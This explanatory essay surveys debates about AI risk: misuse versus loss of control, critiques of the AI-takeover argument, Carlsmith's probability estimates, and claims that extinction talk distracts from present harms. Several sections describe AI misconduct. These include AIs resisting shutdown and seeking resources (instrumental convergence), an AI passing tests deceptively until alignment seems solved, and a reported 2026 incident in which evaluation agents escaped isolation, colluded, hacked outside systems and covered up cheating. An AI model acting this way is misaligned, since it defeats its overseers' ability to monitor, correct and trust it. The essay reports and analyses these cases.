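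Loss of control may be less neglected than it looks. Nielsen calls alignment research "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay to make AI do what customers want. That is true of much everyday alignment work. But a company can sell a polite, useful assistant without knowing whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence, so companies may still fund too little of the research that would matter most.

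### Can safeguards work if the AI can't be trusted?

Companies defend against misuse largely with AI, by training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen conversations. If those systems had aims of their own, they might help an attacker or let a dangerous request through. On this argument, researchers have to make AI trustworthy before they can rely on it to prevent misuse.

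Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give this idea some support. They expect that an AI far more capable than people would usually succeed in resisting misuse if it had a firm goal of doing so. Solving alignment in that sense would also solve much of the misuse problem.

However, retraining the model can remove that protection. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Some safeguards, such as laboratories' checks on orders, also don't depend on how the model behaves.

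Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung spend most of their paper arguing that alignment can make misuse more dangerous. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions. The techniques that make AI follow instructions reliably would remove that obstacle.

They call this a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, because alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be safe enough not to take over and still be hard to turn against other people. Another might be obedient enough to carry out a catastrophic plan but bad at recognising that it should refuse. Researchers who study loss of control often want AI to be corrigible, meaning people can correct it and change its goals. A thief or coup leader could exploit the same property.

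### The case for putting misuse first

The LessWrong post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the main existential risk is people using power selfishly or stupidly. It predicts that AI will become capable of serious harm in the wrong hands well before it could cause serious harm through misalignment. A terrorist needs help only with the parts of a plan that he can't manage himself, while an AI acting against humanity would have to manage the whole plan.

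Events up to late 2026 don't clearly support that order. Hackers had used Claude against real organisations, but AI agents had also broken into real computer systems without being told to. The largest laboratory trial found little sign that AI helped novices do the work needed to make a virus. The argument may still be right about catastrophes, which would require much more than any of these incidents did.

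Misuse could come first without being the greater danger. But the order matters if an early disaster would destroy the institutions needed to handle later ones. The person who started the LessWrong discussion about humans as a risk asked whether somebody with a weaker AI might wreck civilisation before anyone could build a stronger one.

Obedient AI could also be deadly to everyone except its owners. If AI could do all the work, from farming to fighting, its owners would have less reason to keep anyone else alive. Most people could therefore fare about as badly under a perfectly controlled system as under an AI takeover.

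*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* goes further, arguing that companies train AI to be kind and honest, while the people most likely to take over the world would be unusually ruthless. They might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of an AI. A takeover would clearly show that an AI hadn't learned to obey, but its training in kindness might still have partly worked.

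The post acknowledges weaknesses in this case. An AI that took over might care about things that have no value to people, whereas even bad rulers usually like friendship and pleasure. Developers may also train future systems mostly on getting tasks done, with less attention to kindness. The author leans towards preferring an AI takeover, but one commenter concluded from the same arguments that a human takeover would probably be better. Neither view is about which takeover is more likely.

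People's rankings of AI risks can change as they become more or less worried about alignment. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that as late as 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80% or more if anyone built AGI. He now thinks technical alignment has gone "super awesome", but he resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If alignment turns out to be easy, most of the remaining danger will come from how people use AI, but if it is very hard, preventing misuse won't be enough.

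### Is the real problem human frailty?

Some critics think the danger lies in people's failings, so there is no need to study AI takeover separately. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this claim from the media and reconstructed the reasoning behind them. In slightly simplified form, it is:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes to it.
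2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk in this way, and should be doing so anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Frailty here includes ignorance, carelessness and selfishness in the people who design, use or regulate AI. The argument therefore covers more than misuse, since an engineer can carelessly build a misaligned system without misusing anything.

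Swoboda and colleagues argue that the final step is unsupported. Society could work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and researchers may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter. They also doubt that a dangerous outcome always requires human frailty. Several research groups might each act sensibly, and others might still combine their results into something dangerous. A defender could call that a collective failing, but then almost every technological accident would count as human frailty, and the claim would give no guidance.

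The argument also assumes that people can fix the failings in question. Even if a catastrophe would require human failings, fixing them may not be a practical way to prevent it, just as removing oxygen isn't a practical way to prevent house fires. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts disagree so strongly about AI that at least some of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt human judgement. People can learn from their mistakes with most technologies, but they might get only one chance with superintelligence.

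One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so its authors aren't a neutral group. But the paper's objections are to the logic, and readers can check them. The paper also accepts that reducing familiar human failings would lessen many serious AI risks.

### Nielsen's argument about dangerous capabilities

Nielsen thinks both sides give too much weight to whether a person or a machine would do the killing. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill more than 90% of humanity. Nobody knows of one. One possibility is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them.

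If such recipes exist, superintelligence could help people find them much sooner and with much less expertise. Aligning one system wouldn't solve the problem, because armies, criminals or idealists could build others without the same restrictions. A rogue AI could also use the same discoveries. Nielsen therefore thinks the fundamental danger is the power AI makes available, whoever has it.

He concludes that people who find rogue AI implausible are wrong to dismiss existential risk for that reason, and that people who work on alignment may be making matters worse by making AI more useful and profitable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which helped make ChatGPT a success and set off an intense commercial race.

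Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. His conclusion depends on how much their research sped up AI compared with how much danger it removed, and he doesn't measure either.

The strongest reply came from Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher. He argued that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, its aims will decide what happens to everyone, so aligning it really is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that companies will probably fund enough alignment work. A commenter on a copy of Nielsen's essay added that AI systems running robots and infrastructure could kill people without a new weapon, by cutting off basic necessities, so keeping dangerous technologies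 out of reach wouldn't stop them.

The same commenter suggested aligning AI to a rule against developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. Mirror bacteria give some reason for hope, since scientists who had been working towards them recognised the danger and publicly stopped. But every powerful AI would need such a rule, and Nielsen argues that somebody would build an AI without it.

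### Where the remedies agree and where they conflict

Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment and worrying instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Much of the technical work on the two problems overlaps. Companies need similar tools to monitor a suspicious model and a suspicious user, and checking whether a model is hiding its aims is much like looking for a backdoor, a secret trigger that somebody planted to change its behaviour.

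Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think many policies reduce both dangers. Less racing between companies and countries would leave more time for precautions. Independent tests before release could check for both dangerous knowledge and disobedience. Clearer legal liability would give companies a reason to care about the results.

The sharpest conflict is over who should have access to powerful models. Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for terrorists to obtain an unrestricted model and easier for the developer to correct a faulty one. But it leaves the most powerful AI with a few companies and governments. Ngo argues that governments building bioweapons would have AI even if nobody published it, while open models could help others defend themselves. Nielsen also leans towards open models, with low confidence, partly because outsiders can test them more thoroughly.

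The table below simplifies how five remedies would affect three dangers.

| Remedy | Loss of control | Terrorists and criminals | Power grab by AI's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less racing | Helps | Helps | Probably helps |
| Independent testing | Helps | Helps | Helps if it covers internal use |
| Secret weights | Helps | Helps | Can make it worse |
| AI that obeys its owner | Helps | Helps if the owner forbids harmful uses | Makes it worse |
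| AI that refuses harmful orders from anyone | May make AI harder to correct | Helps | Helps |

A government could keep a company's model weights secret and still limit what the company can do with them, for example by giving outside inspectors access to its internal systems. That would ease the conflict, but the inspectors would have to be independent of both the company and the government.

### Where should the next worker go?

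Even someone who is sure that loss of control is the greater danger might do more good by working on misuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose loss of control carries 10 points of risk and has 1,000 people working on it, while misuse carries 3 points and has 100. Assume each doubling of staff cuts either risk by a tenth.

A hundred more people would double the staff working on misuse and remove 0.30 points of risk. On loss of control, they would increase the staff by only 10%, which is about 0.14 of a doubling, so they would remove about 0.14 points. They would remove about twice as much risk by working on misuse, although it is the smaller danger.

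Fairly small changes to the assumptions would reverse this:

- **Staffing.** If about 265 people already worked on misuse, the two choices would be roughly equal. If 1,000 did, perhaps because the count included police and public health staff, the newcomers would remove only 0.04 points from misuse.
- **Size of the risk.** Loss of control would come out ahead if it carried more than about 22 points instead of 10.
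- **Difficulty.** If doubling the staff removed only 4% of the misuse risk, the newcomers would remove 0.12 points, slightly less than on loss of control.
- **Severity.** If a point of loss of control were more than about 2.2 times as bad as a point of misuse, because it more often meant extinction, loss of control would again come first.

The actual number of people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI is uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 300 in 2022. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is now a few thousand. None of these totals separates people working on misuse from those working on loss of control.

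The calculation also assumes that extra work helps. Nielsen thinks much alignment work may do harm, which would strengthen the case for working on something else. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar, warns that badly executed plans to prevent AI-enabled power grabs could backfire too. The profile ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but advises most people to keep it in mind for now and leave direct work to those well placed to do it.

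## How well does the argument for AI takeover stand up to its critics?

Critics who use "doomist" in the fourth sense think that people in AI safety believe in catastrophe out of habit. Such a habit does exist. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists technological disasters predicted within living memory, including nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilisation is still standing. Such fears haven't been present throughout history. The essay finds none in popular discussion during the Industrial Revolution, and only one near match in the later age of trains and electric light, a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out.

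This record of failed predictions is a reason to be slow to believe the next one, but not a strong reason to dismiss it, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Nuclear war is also an odd example of a failed prediction, since the weapons still exist. Palladium's essay accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern.

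### The argument in four steps

The case for an AI takeover is older than chatbots, and its outline has changed little since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

1. Companies build AI that surpasses people at most of the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering.
2. Training gives some of these systems aims that nobody intended.
3. For most aims, staying switched on and gaining resources are useful, so the systems pursue both.
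4. People fail to notice or correct the problem before the systems are too strong to stop.

The second step depends on how developers make these systems. They shape a model's aims by rewarding good behaviour, rather than by writing the aims in line by line. Training strengthens whatever inside the model produced that behaviour. A model that earns high marks for its answers may have learned to be honest or to give answers that graders like. Nobody can easily tell which until the model gets a question that the graders are wrong about.

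The third step is instrumental convergence. Suppose a company tells an AI to earn as much as it can from trading. The AI will earn more with extra computers and nothing if somebody turns it off, so it could seek computers and resist being turned off without any fear of death or love of power. The same would be true if its aim were to cure a disease or prove theorems.

A critic needs to break only one of the four steps. Pinker goes after several of them.

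### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker accepts that machines can think, and treats AI as proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need no immaterial soul. He objects to the way doomers extrapolate. In his view, they treat intelligence as one quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine, whereas he sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In an earlier exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an omnipotent superintelligence.

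Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument relies only on that sense. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper's "proof" that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than both a short, fat man and a tall, thin one, even though it may be hard to say which man is bigger.

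People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Alexander also cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he relies on work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering.

That figure partly reflects which models the researchers compared. Among children aged three to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, AI models have grown in both size and training data, so even skills with little else in common would tend to improve together. The figure also leaves out the ability to carry out a coup, since no benchmark measures it.

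The 80% figure also has no bearing on motives. Two models with identical scores could do very different things with a stranger's bank password. Doomers can't consistently object to this, since they hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. The common factor supports the first step of the takeover argument but neither supports nor weakens the second and third.

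Yudkowsky and Soares concede that intelligence isn't a single quantity. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers “No” and adds that there are still levels AI hasn't reached. The takeover argument can still hold, because it requires only that AI become good enough at the skills that matter in a conflict.

Some sceptics reasonably question whether one AI system would be good enough at all the skills a takeover would need. No human is among the best strategists, salespeople, hackers and engineers at once, and these sceptics expect AI systems to specialise in the same way. They add that an AI would have to outdo other AIs as well as people. But each new generation of general-purpose models has improved at nearly everything together, which people do only while growing up. Companies also want AI that can run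 a large business, which requires many of the same skills as a takeover.

### Who has forecast AI better?

The more damaging part of Alexander's reply concerns Pinker's record of predicting AI progress. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 had no trouble with the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker noted that models at the time couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote of their progress, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

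Pinker told Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker an audience prefers. By that standard, Pinker lost these bets. ITHome reports that he has admitted being wrong about language models in general. He could still be right about what a capable AI would want, which is a separate question and harder to test.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single linear scale of intelligence, but concludes that even the most capable systems should be expected to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. A silly mistake about trophies is therefore poor evidence that a system is stupid, just as a brilliant result in one field is poor evidence that it can do everything else.

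In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous mathematical question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. This result makes it very hard to maintain that such systems can only rearrange what people already know, or that they will level off below human experts. Alexander grants that progress will flatten out eventually, but argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect that to happen at the current level.

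### Doesn't knowledge need experiments?

Pinker also argues that a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is, so it can't become omniscient by thinking alone.

The need for physical experiments limits AI least in mathematics. A program can check an AI's proof within minutes, and the AI can try again thousands of times without running an experiment. Nobody can check a new virus or weapon that way. In the largest laboratory trial, AI gave novices little practical help. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against a general ceiling on AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence about its power over the physical world.

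The usual answer is that an AI wouldn't need to be omniscient to take over. It would need to know more than its opponents, and it could learn a good deal from existing data, hired laboratories and robots. That seems right, but experiments take time and leave traces, such as orders, deliveries and technicians' questions. If Pinker is correct about this, a takeover would probably be slower than in the most frightening stories and people would have more chances to notice it, but he hasn't shown that it couldn't happen.

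Some critics draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, an AI might think faster or remember more than we do, but it couldn't have ideas that we could never understand. These critics also argue that a mind creative enough to invent new science could criticise its own goals, so it couldn't pursue a goal like making paper clips without ever questioning it.

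Deutsch may be right about what people could understand given unlimited time, but in a conflict time is limited. An opponent who did a year's planning every afternoon could win without a single thought that humans can't grasp. The claim about goals is more interesting, though there is plenty of evidence against it among people. Many gifted scientists have worked for murderous governments without their creativity leading them to better values.

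### Would a clever machine want power?

In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker argues that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid" rather than artificially intelligent. He also thinks takeover stories assume that intelligence brings a will to power because the two happen to occur together in humans. In his view, natural selection gave people a desire for status and dominance, and engineers have no reason to copy it.

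Doomers mostly agree with him about natural selection, but they think an AI could kill people without any wish to dominate them. In *AI 2027*, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills people when it finds them "too much of an impediment".

The remark about stupidity confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. A swindler usually understands well what his victims want. An AI could likewise know that people object to becoming paper clips and give their objection no weight. Pinker has a stronger point when he doubts that an advanced society would ever build such an AI and put it in charge. Companies train current models on many aims at once, including helpfulness and honesty, and none of these models resembles the paper clip machine.

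He might have pressed harder on instrumental convergence, where critics who know the literature have found a gap. The phrase can mean either that money, computers and survival are useful for most goals, which is obviously true, or that a capable AI would pursue them so far that humanity lost everything. The modest claim doesn't establish the extreme one, since nearly everyone finds money useful but very few people try to acquire all of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that doomers defend the modest claim and then rely on the extreme one.

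People stop seeking power because they get tired, have other things to do, like their neighbours, or expect the police to catch them. An AI with an open-ended goal and no equal opponents might lack all of these restraints. But an AI might instead have aims it could satisfy with few resources, or a strong aversion to theft. Power would still be useful to it, but it would do nothing worse than ask for a larger budget. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if training produces open-ended goals without such an aversion. This is the weakest part of the takeover argument, because nobody yet knows how often training would do that.

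### Will engineers build in safety?

Pinker's remaining objection is that AI is like other technologies. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that engineers develop it gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety.

An AI, however, unlike a bridge, could behave differently while it is being inspected. *AI 2027* assumes that engineers will test the superintelligent AI and that it will pass without being aligned. In the scenario, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", and the economy booms in the meantime.

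Pinker's reported admission that he hadn't foreseen the companies' recklessness also weakens this objection considerably, because it relies on engineers being careful.

The clearest test so far came in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. An independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

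AI agents have acted outside their instructions, so any claim that they never would was wrong. Even the sceptics in Breakthrough Journal accept that the agents broke rules, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating, though they describe these as learned tactics rather than signs of volition.

That may be true, but the takeover argument depends on systems taking forbidden steps because those steps serve a goal, not on volition. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. No engineer had intended the agents to access other people's computers, but doing so was a means to that end, much as the third step would predict.

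The incident is much weaker evidence that AI would cause extinction. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so it isn't surprising that they tried hacking. They were seeking information about a test, a far less extreme aim than removing humanity, and a company they attacked detected them. The break-in is an observed case of unintended aims and useful subgoals, but it doesn't show that such aims would become extreme or that people couldn't stop a stronger system.

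### Two targets

Some critics accept that AI may have bad aims and ask what else would have to go wrong for it to take over. Doomers often argue that very few possible AIs would have values that are safe for people, so developers will probably fail to build one. One of these critics, a computational physicist, replies that developers shape AIs on purpose rather than picking them at random, and that an AI that insulted every user wouldn't get through development.

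Doomers reply that an AI could seem friendly while pursuing a different goal. The physicist answers that to cause extinction, an AI must also be able to defeat everyone, and that very few possible minds, and none of the eight billion human ones, could do that.

| | Can't defeat humanity | Can defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't want to** | A flawed but useful tool | A powerful friend |
| **Wants to** | A failed attack that warns everyone | Extinction or enslavement |

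On this picture, AI development is a race to give AI safe values before anyone builds one powerful enough to take over the world. Failed attacks help people win that race. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before it was stopped, governments would impose controls, researchers would get more money, and the next rogue AI would face a better defended world.

The obvious answer is that if one AI fails to take over, somebody will build a more capable one. The physicist responds that the path AI development takes matters, because defences might improve faster than rogue AIs do. There could eventually be a thousand trustworthy systems ready to stop each untrustworthy one.

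July's events are discouraging on this last point. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, and OpenAI didn't hear of any objections from the rest. Agents built from the same model may share the same faults, so a thousand of them can be much less effective than a thousand independent guards. Systems from rival companies might make better guards.

The physicist also expects some AIs to attack too early. An AI that thinks a stronger rival will soon replace it may gamble on a small chance of success, and so reveal the danger. A reader objected that this warning might be worth little, because people would have almost no time to use it if the stronger rivals were also hostile, and would have been safe anyway if they were friendly. The objection goes too far in assuming that nothing people do after the early attack can change which sort of rival arrives, but the warning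 would help much less if the rivals arrived within months than if they took ten years.

### How many chances would people get?

A related reply to doomers is that an AI trying to take over would have to avoid being caught at several stages. Developers can examine a model during training, test it before release and monitor it in use. If it escaped, it would still need money, computers and eventually some control over physical things, and people could notice it acquiring them.

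If ten checkpoints each caught half of all takeover attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,024 would get through. But an AI that could recognise tests and behave well during them might pass every test for the same reason, and the ten checkpoints would then protect people little better than one.

The number of attempts matters too. With 1,000 independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. In practice, people would presumably learn from the attempts they caught, which should make later ones harder.

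Real checkpoints have a mixed record. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of its agents both failed in July, but Hugging Face caught what OpenAI had missed. Singal also reports that OpenAI later decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, so at least one company has used a checkpoint to its own disadvantage. The checkpoint argument is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain. It would be stronger if companies could show that their tests work on a model that is trying to pass them.

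### The case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find checkpoints reassuring. They argue in their book that people can practise only on AI too weak to kill them, and must then get it right on the first AI that is strong enough. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, which they can't bring back for repairs after launch. Probes often fail even though their builders are careful.

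Some of the sharpest critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book share much of their concern about AI. In a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend. If AI improves in many smaller steps, the last system that couldn't take over will be quite similar to the first one that could, and what researchers learned from the earlier system may still apply to the later one.

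William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made a similar complaint and also criticized the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI training and evolution. In their example, evolution selected people for having children but ended up with people who use contraception. MacAskill pointed out that AI developers, unlike evolution, can look at how a model behaves in many situations and then correct it. He also argued that an AI with somewhat wrong aims might still prefer a safe bargain with people to a risky war against them.

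These objections undermine the "everyone dies" in the title, which requires that developers almost always fail, but they don't make the risk of a takeover small. A reader could accept all of them and still think there was a one in ten chance of disaster, which is roughly what many safety researchers estimate.

Another sceptical article, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, suggests that the story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI might, for example, design a universal vaccine or help deflect an asteroid. That is possible, but a system that could save the world from such threats would be extraordinarily powerful, which is the first step of the takeover argument. Whether it would use that power well depends on the other steps.

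Marcus disagrees mainly about timing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he tells readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, but accepts that AI has many real risks and that some of what Coxon said was true. Dean Ball is also concerned about AI. In *2023*, an essay on why he is not a doomer, he writes that in 2023 he was already asking how AI compared with earlier technologies and whether it would break the American constitutional order. By 2026 the government's actions against the AI industry had confirmed many of his fears from that time. Marcus and Ball show that a person can reject the urgent form of the takeover argument without thinking that AI is safe.

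### Carlsmith's multiplication

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of each step in the argument for AI takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the estimates to get the probability that all six were true.

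| Premise, in brief | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, acts as an agent and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
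| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities of his premises can double the total. If he had put the third and fifth premises at 60% instead of 40% and left the rest alone, he would have got nearly 12%.

The table shows where people disagree, so it is useful even to someone who distrusts every number in it. Pinker would presumably dispute the third and fourth premises, and the physicist with the bullseyes would dispute the fifth. Marcus might accept most of the premises but change the date.

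Yudkowsky thinks this method makes almost anything look improbable, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His favourite example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Silver went wrong partly by treating the stages as independent. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. People also feel overconfident when they write down 95%, and a list of stages leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith knew his premises were not independent and tried to allow for that, but it is hard to imagine truly believing five alarming premises while judging the sixth.

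Soares objected to Carlsmith's report along these lines, pointing out that one could as easily list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With six of those at 80% each, the chance of survival would be only 26%. The same person could get a low estimate of the risk from one list and a high estimate from the other without learning anything new about AI.

### Are the numbers false precision?

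Pinker sees the opposite danger in long chains of reasoning. In a 2023 exchange with Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he accused people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit". He wrote that they begin with a couple of assumptions, then add one dubious step after another until they are far beyond experience, multiplying their ignorance with each step.

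He is right that uncertainty builds up. Suppose somebody thought the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises could reasonably fall anywhere within 40–90%, 60–95%, 20–60%, 40–90%, 20–70% and 90–100%. Their product could then be anywhere from about 0.3% to about 32%. The reviewers of Carlsmith's premises disagreed even more, with totals from well below one in a million to above 75%.

But the charge of exploiting a long chain of premises doesn't fit Carlsmith well. Each premise he added lowered his overall probability, and he wrote each one down so critics could dispute it. The habit Pinker describes is more dangerous when a writer tells a vivid story without asking how likely the steps are. *AI 2027* runs that risk, because details such as its dozen biological weapons and its drones make one path feel more probable than it is.

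Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares estimates of extinction to late-night talk in a student dormitory, and suggests that Silicon Valley's habit of funding wild business plans has encouraged them. Its more useful criticism, taken from Marcus, is that most of the doomers inside AI companies know very little about the fields their catastrophes would come from. A programmer's opinion about whether a virus could kill everyone isn't worth much. This criticism applies less to the biosecurity specialists the community funds, but it also applies to programmers who are sure that no such catastrophe could happen.

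Carlsmith's 5% is best read as one careful person's judgement. Readers can use it to check whether his opinions are consistent, and they can see what would change them, but a government can't use it to determine whether the true risk is 1% or 20%.

### Do believers change their minds?

If the belief rested on apocalyptic habit, its holders' risk estimates would stay fixed or only rise. Carlsmith's rose within about a year. Alexander's has fallen since 2023, even though AI became far more capable in that time and he won his argument with Pinker about language models. Two people are a small sample, but Alexander's lower estimate is some evidence against that explanation.

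In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith described becoming more frightened as AI models improved, although he had expected them to improve. He reasoned that a person who can foresee being more alarmed later should probably be more alarmed already. This is a sensible rule about probabilities, but he also recognised the risk that someone who expects to become more worried can talk himself into worrying now, whether or not the evidence ever comes.

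Predictions with dates give outsiders a better way to check the argument. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for AI to reach human level. Their median estimates were somewhat later, and nobody in the scenario dies of the AI's weapons until 2030. Pinker noted in late November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away, and he set the year beside Alexander's odds of extinction, which makes it sound like the date of the apocalypse. Still, *AI 2027* attaches years to a sequence of events, so by the end of the decade anybody will be able to see how much of it happened and whether its authors revised their views to match.

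## Does warning of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Even a sincere and well-argued warning of extinction can do damage if it leads people to ignore every other concern. Scholars of AI ethics have made this complaint since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers who study present harms objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the AI industry was already doing to people.

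A few months later, an editorial in Nature urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). The editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race for powerful AI, which suited the companies, and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

Critics still say much the same. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies point to frightening possibilities to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, calls the extinction claims overblown. In Democracy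 Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says AI executives are lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* adds war to the list of present harms. It cites 2024 reporting that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The article argues that speculation about disobedient AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does what its users want, as Lavender did.

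"Distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that money moves away from them, or that lawmakers neglect them. Any of these could be true without the others, so an experiment on newspaper readers is very weak evidence of how a foundation spends its money.

### The argument and its gaps

Swoboda and colleagues, who also examined the argument from human frailty, collected versions of the distraction argument from the media and set out its premises. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

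- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future systems.

If it has these effects, the argument runs, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that talk of extinction causes investment in AI and lets executives dominate policy debates. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play down the risks. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that doomers who said AGI was close gave the companies free publicity and made governments want their products.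 That is plausible, but it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

Even if all four effects are real, present harms lose out only if attention and money are so limited that giving more to extinction risk leaves less for present harms. Growing concern about extinction might instead make people take every danger from AI more seriously. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

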